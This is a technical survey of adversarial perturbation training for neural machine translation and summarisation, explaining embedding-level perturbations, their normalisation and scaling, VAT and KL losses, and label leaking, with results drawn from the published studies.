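# Adversarial perturbation training for neural machine translation and summarisation

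## What adversarial perturbations are and why translation models were trained on them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, chosen to increase the model's error as much as a change of that size can. Adversarial perturbation training finds such changes during training and teaches the model to give the right output despite them. Researchers first applied it to image classifiers in the mid-2010s, then to text classifiers, and in 2018 and 2019 to neural machine translation. It also suits summarisation, since the same kind of network can read a long text and write a short one.

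### How a translation model reads, writes and learns

The chapter *Machine Translation* in Jurafsky and Martin's draft textbook (2026) presents the encoder-decoder model as the standard design for translation. The model first splits the input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, from a fixed vocabulary that commonly has 8,000 to 32,000 entries. For each token, it looks up an embedding, which is a vector of learned numbers, often several hundred of them. The encoder turns these embeddings into a second sequence of vectors, one per token, in which each vector also reflects the rest of the sentence. The decoder then generates the output one token at a time, using the encoder's vectors and the tokens generated so far to assign each vocabulary entry a probability of coming next.

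Training requires pairs of texts: a source x and a reference output y that a person wrote. The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood of the reference,

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log P(y \mid x; \theta) = -\sum_{j} \log P(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x; \theta),$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, $y_j$ for the j-th token of the reference and $y_{<j}$ for the tokens before it. If a model gives the three tokens of a short reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, their product is 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02. A model that was certain of every correct token would have a loss of zero.

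During training, the previous words $y_{<j}$ always come from the reference, a practice called teacher forcing. In use there is no reference, so the decoder continues from its own output, and one wrong word can cause errors in the words that follow.

Most of the translation research on this subject measures quality with BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in *BLEU* (2002). It counts what proportion of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in a reference translation. Each is counted at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so if the reference is "The cat is on the mat", an output consisting of "the" seven times gets 2/7 for single words. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four proportions times a brevity penalty, which is 1 for outputs longer than the reference and $e^{1-r/c}$ otherwise, where c is the length of the output and r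 that of the reference. The score lies between 0 and 1, though most papers multiply it by 100. In the original tests a human translator scored only 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two, so a BLEU score means little unless it is compared with another from the same test set. Jurafsky and Martin say such overlap scores are best for judging changes to a single system, which is mostly how the studies below use them.

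*ROUGE* (2004) introduced the counterpart of BLEU for summaries, a family of measures that count the word runs, word sequences and word pairs a machine summary shares with summaries written by people. ROUGE emphasises recall, which is how much of the human summary the machine recovers, whereas BLEU measures how much of the machine's output matches the reference.

### Typos and single words

Translation models that scored well on edited text did badly on text with spelling mistakes. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested systems translating TED talks from French, German and Czech into English after adding several kinds of errors to the source text. For the natural errors, they collected real misspellings from sources such as Wikipedia edit histories and language learners' essays, and misspelled every word for which they had an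 example, which was 40 to 51% of the words in the test sets. The other kinds of errors were artificial. The BLEU scores below are for one system per language, with a different design for French than for the other two.

| Source text | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 42.54 | 34.22 | 29.65 |
| Natural errors | 17.42 | 10.68 | 11.88 |
| Two adjacent letters swapped in each word | 10.52 | 3.39 | 2.94 |
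| One letter per word replaced by a neighbouring key | 8.26 | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| All letters of each word shuffled | 1.71 | 0.29 | 0.66 |

This is a harsh test, since hardly anyone makes a typo in every word, but people can read a good deal of such text. A German speaker easily translated a sentence with scrambled letters inside its words, while one of the systems produced repetitive text about the features of "Cambridge Universtten". A spelling checker didn't help much. Google Translate's French score fell from 43.3 to 16.7 with natural errors and recovered only to 21.4 after automatic correction. In Czech, correction made the score slightly worse.

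Belinkov and Bisk then trained models on damaged text, and the models improved mainly on the kinds of damage they had seen. A French model trained on keyboard typos scored 38.88 on keyboard typos but 16.86 on natural errors, no better than the model without this training. Training on a mixture of shuffled letters, typos and natural errors worked best on average. It raised the score on natural errors to 31.77 but lowered the score on clean text from 42.54 to 36.97.

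Far smaller changes can also spoil a translation. In *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation*, Cheng, Tu and colleagues (2018) gave a model a Chinese sentence that it translated as "They are not afraid of difficulties to make Go AI." When they replaced one word, *bupa*, with its synonym *buwei*, the translation became "They are not afraid to make Go AI." Swapping one word for a synonym in every sentence of a test set changed 69.74% of the translations. That figure somewhat overstates the harm, because a changed translation isn't necessarily worse, and the old and new outputs still had a BLEU of 79.01 against each other. The Transformer, which soon replaced the older recurrent networks, had the same weakness. In *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019) changed "he" to "she" in a Chinese sentence, and the translation changed from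 "he is a handicapped person" to "one of her handicapped people".

### From pixels to embeddings

None of these typos and synonyms was chosen to fool a particular model. Work on images had already shown that deliberately chosen changes can do much more damage. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every pixel of a panda photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and a strong classifier labelled it a gibbon. They attributed the effect to the way a linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. If an input has n numbers, the weights have average size m, and an attacker moves each number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by εmn. With thousands of pixels, even a tiny ε can shift the total enough to change the model's output. Random noise of the same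 size mostly cancels out in the sum.

Their remedy was to train on clean and attacked images together. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a network misread 89.4% of attacked images without this training and 17.9% with it. Networks trained on random noise of the same size still misread 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise, so the improvement depended on how the perturbations were chosen. The error on unaltered digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Many later researchers working on language hoped to improve both robustness to attack and accuracy on unaltered inputs in the same way.

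Text is harder to perturb slightly than an image. A pixel can become a little brighter, but no word lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog", and replacing a whole word is a large change that a reader can see. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) left the words unchanged and perturbed their embeddings, which are continuous vectors and can move by any amount in any direction. The gradient of the loss, which ordinary training already computes, indicates the most harmful direction. On a set of film reviews, the classifier's error rate fell from 7.39% to 5.91% with virtual adversarial training (VAT). This variant trains the model to give the same output probabilities for the perturbed input as for the clean one. As with the digits, random perturbations helped less than adversarial ones.

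Cheng and colleagues (2018) trained translation models on random changes, either replacing some words with others that had similar embeddings or adding a little random noise to every embedding. They trained the encoder to produce similar vectors for the clean and altered sentences, and the decoder to produce the reference for both. In *Effective Adversarial Regularization for Neural Machine Translation*, Sato, Suzuki and Kiyono (2019) applied Miyato's gradient-based shifts to the encoder's embeddings, the decoder's, or both. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019) used token-level adversarial replacement, which uses the gradient to pick real words as harmful replacements.

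### The min-max objective

One formula covers most of these methods. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it for image classifiers. With embeddings as the input it reads

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, e(x) + \delta, y) \right],$$

where e(x) is the sequence of embeddings of the source text, δ is the perturbation, and ε, the perturbation strength, is the greatest length δ may have. The inner part is a search for the δ within that limit that makes the loss on one training pair as large as possible. The outer part is ordinary training, except that it lowers the average of these worst-case losses. In practice the two alternate: for each batch of sentences the training program looks for a bad δ with the parameters fixed, then updates the parameters with δ fixed.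 Sato and colleagues, like Goodfellow before them, also kept the loss on clean inputs and minimised a weighted sum of the two.

A low value of the objective guarantees that no permitted perturbation can make the loss large. In practice the guarantee is weaker because nobody can solve the inner search exactly for a large network. Training therefore uses a harmful δ that may not be the worst one. Mądry and colleagues found that approximate searches from many random starting points ended at very similar losses, which is reassuring, but they tested classifiers of small images, not translation models. They also found that networks needed considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images.

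The other weakness is the set of perturbations the formula permits. A typo or a synonym replaces one embedding with another, or changes how the word splits into tokens, and the result may lie well outside a small ball around the original embeddings. Most points inside the ball correspond to no word, so no user could type them. Only an experiment can show whether a model that resists small shifts of its embeddings also handles misspellings.

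### Better translations or sturdier ones

Because an attacker has no access to the embedding layer, Miyato and colleagues proposed their method solely as regularisation, a way to keep a model from fitting its training examples too closely so that it does better on new ones. Sato and colleagues took the same view. Their best setting raised a Transformer's BLEU, averaged over five models, from 29.15 to 30.13 on one English-German test set and from 25.19 to 26.06 on another. These are gains in clean quality, the score on unaltered input, and do not show how the model would handle a typo.

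The other aim is robustness, which is how much of its quality on clean input a model keeps when that input changes. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes ordinary risk, the expected loss on naturally occurring inputs, from adversarial risk, the expected loss on the worst input near each of them, which need not resemble anything natural. Either risk can fall without the other. Belinkov and Bisk's mixed training improved robustness but lowered clean quality, whereas BLEU rose on both clean and altered input in the 2018 experiments of Cheng and colleagues, which makes those results easy to misread. Cheng and colleagues randomly altered five words in each sentence of their Chinese-English validation set. The table gives each BLEU score, followed in brackets by the share of the clean score that remained.

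| Training | Clean | Five words replaced | Five words swapped with a neighbour | Five words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.38 | 21.03 (51%) | 32.96 (80%) | 28.65 (69%) |
| With random replacement | 43.57 | 30.42 (70%) | 36.16 (83%) | 31.77 (73%) |
| With random noise on embeddings | 44.44 | 24.57 (55%) | 35.81 (81%) | 30.90 (70%) |

Both models trained with perturbations scored higher than the ordinary model in every column. The model trained with noise on its embeddings scored highest of the three on clean text, but when words were moved or deleted it kept almost the same share of its score as the ordinary model, so most of its lead on damaged text was the lead it already had on clean text. Random replacement did make the model more robust, especially to replaced words, the damage most similar to its training. Some of the loss in every row is unavoidable, because a sentence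 with five words deleted no longer contains everything in the reference translation.

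## Computing a worst-case perturbation of the word embeddings

Training programs approximate the inner maximisation of the min-max objective with one gradient computation. Researchers write the one-line formula for this estimate in slightly different ways, which can change the size of the perturbation by a factor of five or more.

### One training step

Take a source sentence of n tokens with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$ and a reference translation y. In gold-label adversarial training the model learns to give the reference output for the perturbed input. With the method of Sato and colleagues, one step goes like this:

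1. The model reads the unaltered embeddings, and the program computes the loss L on the reference.
2. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, yields $a_i = \nabla_{e_i} L$ for every token. These numbers tell how fast the loss would rise if each entry of embedding i grew a little.
3. The program scales the gradients to the length ε, which gives a perturbation $r_i$ for each token.
4. It adds them: $e_i' = e_i + r_i$.
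5. The model reads the perturbed embeddings, and the program computes a second loss against the same reference.
6. The optimiser updates the parameters to lower the clean loss plus λ times the perturbed loss.

Sato and colleagues set both ε and the loss weight λ to 1. Ordinary training already includes the first forward and backward pass, so the method adds only the second, which roughly doubles the computation.

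Each position in the sentence gets its own perturbation, so the embeddings of a word that occurs twice can move in two different directions. Miyato and colleagues treat the perturbation as a constant during the update, so backpropagation doesn't go through the steps that compute it.

Dropout complicates this step by switching off a random part of the network in each pass, so the network that receives the perturbed embeddings may differ from the one whose gradient produced them. In *FreeLB*, a method for fine-tuning language classifiers, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) took three gradient steps per update and kept the same parts switched off throughout. Their median scores over five runs on three language-understanding tests were 88.13, 71.12 and 91.42, compared with 87.14, 69.31 and 90.93 when the pattern changed from step to step. Scores were higher with a fixed pattern on all three tests,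 but only the second difference was larger than the standard deviation between runs.

### Deriving the formula

Lay the gradients of all the tokens end to end to form one long vector a, and do the same with the shifts to form r (the δ of the min-max objective). For a short r, the loss behaves almost like a straight line:

$$L(e + r) \approx L(e) + a \cdot r, \qquad a \cdot r = \|a\| \, \|r\| \cos\varphi,$$

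where φ is the angle between the two vectors. The choice of r has no influence on ‖a‖. To make the product as large as possible with ‖r‖ ≤ ε, r must therefore use its full length and point exactly along a, so that cos φ = 1. This gives

$$r = \varepsilon \frac{a}{\|a\|}, \qquad L(e + r) - L(e) \approx \varepsilon \|a\|.$$

The linear approximation comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. Their image version limited the change to each pixel instead of the total length of the perturbation, so it used only the sign of each gradient entry.

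Putting the result back into the training objective shows what the method penalises. The clean loss plus λ times the perturbed loss is approximately

$$(1 + \lambda) L + \lambda \varepsilon \|a\|,$$

so the model has to fit the reference and also keep its loss from depending steeply on the embeddings.

Dividing by ‖a‖ discards the size of the gradient. A sentence that the model translates confidently, with a small gradient, therefore gets as long a shift as one it translates badly, though the rise in loss differs. Summing or averaging the loss over the output tokens also gives the same r.

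Miyato and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the gradient of the log-probability, because the log-probability falls as the loss rises. Sato and colleagues also define their function as the log-probability, but choose the r that maximises it, which taken literally would make the reference translation more probable. Their text describes r as the worst case, so they clearly intend the opposite, but anyone copying the formula should use the gradient of the negative log-likelihood.

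The approximation ignores curvature, so it is more accurate for short shifts than for long ones. Halving ε halves the estimated rise in loss but shrinks the largest neglected term to about a quarter. In *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*, Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021) instead take several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient for each. Zhu and colleagues found some evidence that the loss is fairly regular around an embedded sentence. In fine-tuned classifiers, they searched from 100 random starting points for the worst shift of up to 1% of the embedded text's norm, and the searches ended at almost the same loss. Mądry and colleagues had reported the same for images, but neither result covers a decoder that writes a whole sentence.

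The derivation holds for any loss whose gradient is nonzero at the unperturbed input. In virtual adversarial training the gradient is zero there, so the method must start from a small random perturbation.

### One limit for the sentence or one for each token

Suppose a sentence has three tokens with two-dimensional embeddings, their gradients are (3, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0), and ε is 1. The full gradient has length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so the formula divides each token's gradient by 5. The alternative is to divide each token's gradient by its own length.

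| | Gradient | Whole-sentence scaling | Per-token scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (3, 0) | (0.6, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Token 2 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| Token 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Total length of the shift | | 1 | 1.41 |
| Estimated rise in loss | | 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 |

Per-token scaling raises the loss more only because it uses a longer shift. With the same length of 1.41, whole-sentence scaling would raise the loss by 7.07, slightly more than the 7 from per-token scaling. Both methods correctly solve a maximisation problem, but whole-sentence scaling limits the combined length of all the shifts, while per-token scaling limits the length of each one.

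The gap between per-token and whole-sentence scaling widens with the length of the text. If every token has a nonzero gradient, per-token shifts have a combined length of ε√n, which is five times the length under whole-sentence scaling for a text of 25 tokens and 30 times for an article of 900. The estimated rise in loss is up to √n times as large, and reaches that limit when all the tokens have equally long gradients.

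Two of the main translation papers normalise the gradient differently. Sato and colleagues divide each token's gradient $a_i$ by the norm of the whole vector a. (When they also perturb the decoder's embeddings, they scale those by a separate norm, so the perturbation on each side has norm ε.) Takase and Kiyono (2021), in *Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training*, say they follow Sato and colleagues and use the same hyperparameters, but their formula divides each token's gradient by that token's own norm. If both formulas match the code used in the experiments, then for a sentence of 25 tokens, ε = 1 gave a perturbation about five times as long in the later experiments.

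The difference may be only in notation. Takase and Kiyono thank Motoki Sato for sharing his code, so their program may well have computed the same thing as his. The instructions for that code, pfnet-research's *Virtual Adversarial Training for NMT (Transformer model)* (2019), set ε to 1.0 on the command line and include options for perturbing the encoder, the decoder or both, but don't specify the norm. The only way to settle this is to check the line of code that computes the norm, which anyone reproducing either set of results should do before reusing ε = 1.

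Token 3 in the example has a zero gradient, so per-token scaling divides zero by zero. Programs usually prevent this error by adding a tiny constant to the norm. Shadow, a software library for semi-supervised learning, does this in its virtual adversarial training code, which computes one norm over each whole input in a batch. Even with the constant, per-token scaling moves unimportant words as far as important ones. If token 3 had the gradient (0.001, 0), its shift would be (1, 0), the same length as token 1's shift, for an estimated rise of only 0.001.

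Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, nevertheless criticise the single limit as insensitive to differences between tokens. For the one-step formula that seems wrong, or at least incomplete, because under whole-sentence scaling $r_i$ is proportional to $a_i$, so tokens with larger gradients already move further. Li and Qiu's hybrid method normalises each token's gradient separately, multiplies each token's shift by that shift's length relative to the longest in the sentence, and then holds the total within ε. With BERT, a pre-trained language model, this raised accuracy from 70.0% to 73.0% on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and from 86.0% to 87.5% on a paraphrase test. But RTE scores are noisy. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with a larger model, the standard deviation was 1.2 to 1.7 points across runs that differed only in the random seed. The gain may be real, but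 it comes from classification, and neither translation study reports a comparison of the two scalings.

### Why a random shift of the same length does little

In a space with many dimensions almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. If r points in a random direction in D dimensions, the cosine of its angle with a averages zero and has a typical size of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi D}}.$$

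A sentence of 25 tokens with 512 numbers per embedding has D = 12,800, and the formula gives about 0.007. A random shift of length ε therefore changes the loss by about 0.007 ε‖a‖, and half the time it lowers the loss. A random shift that raises the loss would have to be about 140 times as long to raise it as much as the adversarial shift does, and the linear estimate would break down well before that length.

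Miyato and colleagues call it a common misconception that adversarial training is the same as training on noisy examples. To show the difference, they ran a control that replaced the adversarial perturbations with Gaussian noise. The table gives error rates on film reviews and on DBpedia, a dataset of Wikipedia pages to be classified by topic. All the models also used dropout on the embeddings.

| Training | Film reviews | DBpedia |
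|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 7.39% | 0.90% |
| Random, labelled examples | 7.20% | 0.85% |
| Random, labelled and unlabelled examples | 6.78% | – |
| Gold-label adversarial | 6.21% | 0.79% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% | 0.76% |

The fairest comparison on the film reviews is between gold-label adversarial training, with an error rate of 6.21%, and random noise on labelled examples, with 7.20%, because both use the same data. Virtual adversarial training also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews, and part of its lead over the model without perturbation must come from them, since random noise improved by 0.42 points when it had them too. On DBpedia, which has no unlabelled examples, the differences are small in absolute terms. An error rate of 0.85% means 595 mistakes on the 70,000 test pages, and 0.79% means 553.

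Averaging over random directions cancels the term a · r and leaves the curvature, so training on random noise penalises sharp bends in the loss, whereas training on adversarial shifts penalises its slope. Cheng and colleagues' translation model gained three BLEU points on clean text when trained with random noise on its embeddings. Random perturbation barely raises the loss at each step, but it may still be useful as regularisation, especially as it needs no extra gradient computation.

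### Longer embeddings make a fixed perturbation weaker

With a fixed ε, training can reduce the perturbed loss without making the model more stable. Suppose training makes every embedding ten times as long and the weights that first multiply the embeddings ten times smaller. The model's output for every clean sentence stays the same, but the loss changes only a tenth as much when an embedding moves a given distance. Both ‖a‖ and the rise ε‖a‖ therefore fall to a tenth. In the three-token example, the rise would drop from 5 to 0.5.

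Miyato and colleagues block this route by normalising the embeddings before perturbing them. If $v_k$ is the embedding of word k in the vocabulary and $f_k$ is how often the word occurs in the training data as a share of all words, the model uses

$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}, \qquad \mathrm{E}(v) = \sum_j f_j v_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(v) = \sum_j f_j \left(v_j - \mathrm{E}(v)\right)^2,$$

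with a separate mean and variance for each of the embedding's entries. Take a vocabulary of two words whose embeddings are single numbers, 1 and 5, with frequencies 0.75 and 0.25. The mean is 2 and the variance 3, so the normalised values are −0.58 and 1.73. If training multiplies both embeddings by ten, the mean becomes 20 and the variance 300, and the normalised values are again −0.58 and 1.73. Stretching all the embeddings together therefore gains nothing. Single words have more freedom, because a rare word hardly affects the variance and could still acquire a long vector.

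Normalisation alone didn't improve the classifier. Without perturbation, the error rate on film reviews was 7.33% with ordinary embeddings and 7.39% with normalised ones, and on DBpedia it was 0.87% and 0.90%. The gains in the table above therefore come from the perturbations.

Normalising the embeddings also gives them a known scale, which helps in choosing ε. Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev (2017) used this scale in *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training*, where the model labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. Once every entry has variance 1, the expected squared length of a sentence's embeddings is D, the total number of entries, so they set ε = α√D. The factor α is then roughly the length of the perturbation as a fraction of the length of the sentence's embeddings. Their ε grows with sentence length, as the total perturbation does under per-token scaling, but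 each token's share still depends on the gradient. They tried values of α from 0.001 to 0.1 and chose 0.01 for Spanish and one English dataset and 0.05 for everything else. At α = 1 the perturbation would be as long as the sentence's own embeddings and could change the sentence's meaning.

Other researchers let the perturbation grow with the embedding instead of fixing the embedding's scale. *Word Embedding Perturbation for Sentence Classification* (2018) multiplies the embeddings elementwise by a matrix of ones and perturbs the ones. If the embeddings become ten times as large, they therefore move ten times as far, and the loss rises by the same amount as before.

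Wang, Gong and Liu (2019), in *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training*, set ε to a fixed fraction of each word's vector length. They perturb the output embeddings, the vectors the model multiplies with its internal state h to score each word of the vocabulary. A word's score is a plain product of the two vectors, so the worst shift is exactly −εh/‖h‖, which lowers the score of the correct word by ε‖h‖. Computing this shift needs no linear approximation and almost no extra computation. They too treat the shift as a constant during the update. When they let gradients flow through the term ε‖h‖, the training error diverged within a few epochs.

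The formulas of Sato and colleagues and of Takase and Kiyono include no normalisation, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately omitted it. Their embeddings may be less likely to grow than those in Miyato's classifier. Fine-tuning is short, which leaves less time for growth. The original Transformer also adds a position vector of fixed size to each embedding, so embeddings that grew tenfold would drown out the information about word order. Neither factor guarantees that a fixed ε stays equally large relative to the embeddings throughout a long training run.

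### How large ε = 1 is in a Transformer

Whether a shift of length 1 is large depends on the length of the embeddings. Common Transformer programs start training with embeddings of length about 1 and multiply them by the square root of their dimension before the encoder reads them. For 512 dimensions that factor is 22.6. The perturbation may enter before or after the multiplication, and either whole-sentence or per-token scaling may apply, so ε = 1 has four possible meanings. For a sentence of 25 tokens at the start of training, the length of the perturbation as a share of the length of all the embeddings is:

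| | Whole-sentence scaling | Per-token scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Added before the multiplication | 20% | 100% |
| Added after the multiplication | 0.9% | 4.4% |

The largest figure is 113 times the smallest. Sato and colleagues add r to the vector taken directly from the embedding matrix, and their formulas leave out the multiplication, so the paper alone isn't enough to tell which row applies.

Experiments on other tasks make the lower row more plausible. Yasunaga and colleagues settled on perturbations of 1% to 5% and warned against α = 1, which is a perturbation of 100%. Miyato and colleagues found that ε = 5 worked very well on film reviews averaging 239 words. With 256 normalised entries per word, the embeddings of such a review have a norm of about 247, so the perturbation was about 2% of that. These experiments used taggers and classifiers, though, and a translation model might tolerate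 a different amount.

The same ε can also give perturbations of different relative size within one study. Sato and colleagues used ε = 1 for both recurrent networks and Transformers, whose embeddings may differ in length. Takase and Kiyono kept the same settings for a base Transformer and a big one, whose embeddings have 1,024 entries and are multiplied by 32. If the perturbation is added after the multiplication, a per-token shift of length 1 is 4.4% of an embedding's length in the base model but 3.1% in the big one.

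## Choosing the training loss and where to perturb

Adversarial training also needs a target output to train the model towards when it reads the perturbed embeddings. The perturbation can be applied to the encoder's input embeddings, the decoder's, or both. Sato and colleagues tried two losses with all three placements on the same translation data.

### The reference or the model's own output as the target

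Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, treat both losses as one formula with different targets. The loss measures how far the model's output probabilities for the perturbed input lie from a target distribution. Ideally the target would be the true probability of each output, which nobody knows. Gold-label adversarial training gives all the probability to the reference, so the loss becomes −log p(y | x, r), the usual negative log-likelihood with perturbed embeddings. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) uses the model's current output for the clean input as the target:

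$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, r)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Training minimises the weighted sum L + λA, where A can be either perturbed loss.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and at some position the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the clean input and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the perturbed one. The gold-label loss on the perturbed input is −log 0.5 = 0.69 if the reference has the first token there and −log 0.3 = 1.20 if it has the second. The VAT loss is 0.085 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the reference. VAT therefore can't correct a wrong translation, and only the clean loss can do that. But if the first two tokens are "big" and "large", and both would be good translations, the gold-label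 loss penalises the model a second time for giving probability to the one the reference doesn't use. VAT doesn't add this penalty, because it only trains the model to keep the probabilities it gives on the clean input.

Computing the KL divergence over whole translations would require summing over every possible output sentence. Practical implementations instead feed the decoder the reference's earlier tokens, compute the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position, and add up the results. So in translation, VAT still uses the reference as decoder input, though not as the target.

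Miyato and colleagues compute the clean distribution with a constant copy of the parameters, so an update only pulls the perturbed output towards the clean one. The formulas in the translation papers use the same θ for both outputs, so it is unclear whether gradients also flow through the clean output. If they do, the model can lower the loss by making its clean predictions less certain. *SMART* (2019), a method for fine-tuning pre-trained language models, deliberately treats the two outputs alike by adding the divergence in the opposite direction, which raises the loss in the example from 0.085 to 0.177. *RanAT4BIE* (2025), on extracting information from biomedical texts, gives the same symmetric formula.

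The KL term is also still used for images. One baseline in *SORA* (2026) is TRADES, which adds the term to the clean loss with a weight of 6 and searches for each perturbation in ten steps.

Rim, Heo and Choi (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Contrastive Learning in NLP*, kept the gold-label loss and added a third term that pulls a perturbed token's internal vector towards that of its clean counterpart and away from those of other tokens in the batch. They report better BLEU scores, but their language-modelling results were erratic. On a small dataset, perplexity (which is lower when a model predicts text better) was 36.13 without any perturbation and 36.46 with gold-label training alone. With the third term, it was 29.08 using ten comparison tokens but 36.85 using twenty.

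### Finding a direction when the gradient is zero

The one-step formula r = εa/‖a‖ needs a nonzero gradient, but the gradient of the KL loss is zero at r = 0. The perturbed and clean outputs are identical there, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero. Sato and colleagues introduce VAT by substituting the KL loss into their gold-label equations. Taken literally, this would mean dividing zero by zero.

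Miyato and colleagues solve this by using the curvature. Near a minimum the loss behaves like a bowl:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r,$$

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to r. Among all r of length ε, the divergence is largest along the direction u in which the bowl is steepest, the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue μ. That gives r = εu and a loss of about ½ε²μ. The loss therefore grows with the square of ε, not in proportion to ε as the rise in the gold-label loss does. The sign of r makes no difference to this estimate, because −εu raises the divergence just as much.

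Computing H for a whole sentence would be far too expensive, but the program only needs the product of H with a vector, and one gradient supplies it:

1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Shift the embeddings by ξd, where ξ is tiny (one millionth in the image experiments), and compute the KL divergence from the clean output.
3. Backpropagate to get the gradient g at that point, which is approximately ξHd.
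4. Set r = εg/‖g‖.

Multiplying by H stretches d most along the direction of highest curvature. Suppose there are two dimensions with curvatures of 4 and 1, ε = 1 and a random start of (0.6, 0.8). The start gives a divergence of ½(4 × 0.36 + 1 × 0.64) = 1.04. One multiplication gives (2.4, 0.8), which rescales to (0.95, 0.32) and raises the divergence to 1.85. A second round would reach 1.99, close to the maximum of 2 at (1, 0).

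Repeating the steps is called power iteration, and Miyato and colleagues found no substantial gain from more than one round. In a two-class classifier, one number determines both probabilities, so the loss curves in only one direction, and a single step from any random start finds it. A translation model computes thousands of probabilities at every position, so its loss can curve in many directions, and one step gives a mixture of them weighted towards the most sharply curved. With one round, each update needs three backward passes, one more than adversarial training with gold labels.

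Zuo and colleagues start from Gaussian noise, add a step along the KL gradient at that point and shorten the result if it exceeds ε. The noise remains part of their perturbation, whereas Miyato and colleagues use the random vector only to find a direction and then discard it. Takase and Kiyono use no random vector. As they describe it, their method takes the direction from the gradient of the ordinary loss on the reference, which training computes anyway, and uses the KL divergence only as the loss on the perturbed input. This saves a pass, but the perturbation is then the worst case for the ordinary loss rather than for the KL divergence. The difference hardly matters in a two-class classifier, where both gradients lie along the same line, but in translation they can point in quite different directions. It is unclear how much the shortcut lowers quality, if at all.

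*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (2020) drops the search for a harmful direction. It reports results that match or exceed those of *SMART* and FreeLB on many tasks, as well as gains over ordinary fine-tuning on text generation. In the image experiments of Miyato and colleagues, by contrast, the search helped. The error rate on handwritten digits was 1.11% without perturbation, 0.84% with random perturbations, 0.71% with perturbations computed from the gold labels and limited in total length, and 0.64% with VAT. Those networks were trained from scratch, however, and a pre-trained model may benefit less from the search.

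Another choice is whether the update should account for r's dependence on the parameters. Miyato and colleagues ignore this dependence because its gradient takes a lot of computation and is noisy, and they say that including it hurts performance. Zuo and colleagues include it. In their translation experiments, with results averaged over three runs, BLEU rose as follows.

| Training | English to Vietnamese | German to English | French to English |
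|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.3 | 34.7 | 38.2 |
| Gold-label | 31.0 | 34.8 | 38.8 |
| KL loss, perturbation held constant (*SMART*) | 31.5 | 35.5 | 38.9 |
| KL loss, gradient through the perturbation | 32.8 | 36.8 | 39.7 |

The last step gained 0.8 to 1.3 points, more than the switch from the gold-label to the KL loss. Their explanation is that this training accounts for how the perturbation will respond to each model update, so perturbations are less likely to become too strong for the model to fit the clean data.

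### Label leaking

Sato and colleagues and Zuo and colleagues both attribute the better results of the KL loss to label leaking. The term comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). Kurakin and colleagues trained a classifier on a large collection of photographs with one-step perturbations and found that it was much more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. They reasoned that a one-step perturbation is a simple, predictable function of the true label, so the network learns to recognise the perturbation and infer the label from it. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack used the true label but wrongly when it didn't.

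Label leaking vanished when they built perturbations without the true label or in several steps. They recommended using the model's most likely label or the VAT loss instead. In the digit classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues, they found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, too few for anyone to have noticed earlier.

In a translation model, such a leak has an obvious route. The decoder predicts each token from the tokens before it, but the gradient at those earlier embeddings comes from the loss of the whole sentence, including the token to be predicted. A gold-label perturbation therefore carries information about the next word into the embeddings the model uses to predict it. With the KL loss, the model gains nothing by using this information, because its target is its own output without the perturbation. This holds even when the perturbation's direction comes from the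 reference, as in Takase and Kiyono's version.

This is plausible, but the translation evidence for it is indirect. Neither Sato and colleagues nor Zuo and colleagues compare perturbations made with and without the reference, as the definition requires. The *SMART* baseline in the table above differs from gold-label training in more than its loss, because it also limits how far the parameters move. The model's own probabilities may also be a better target than a single reference translation, which would explain the same scores.

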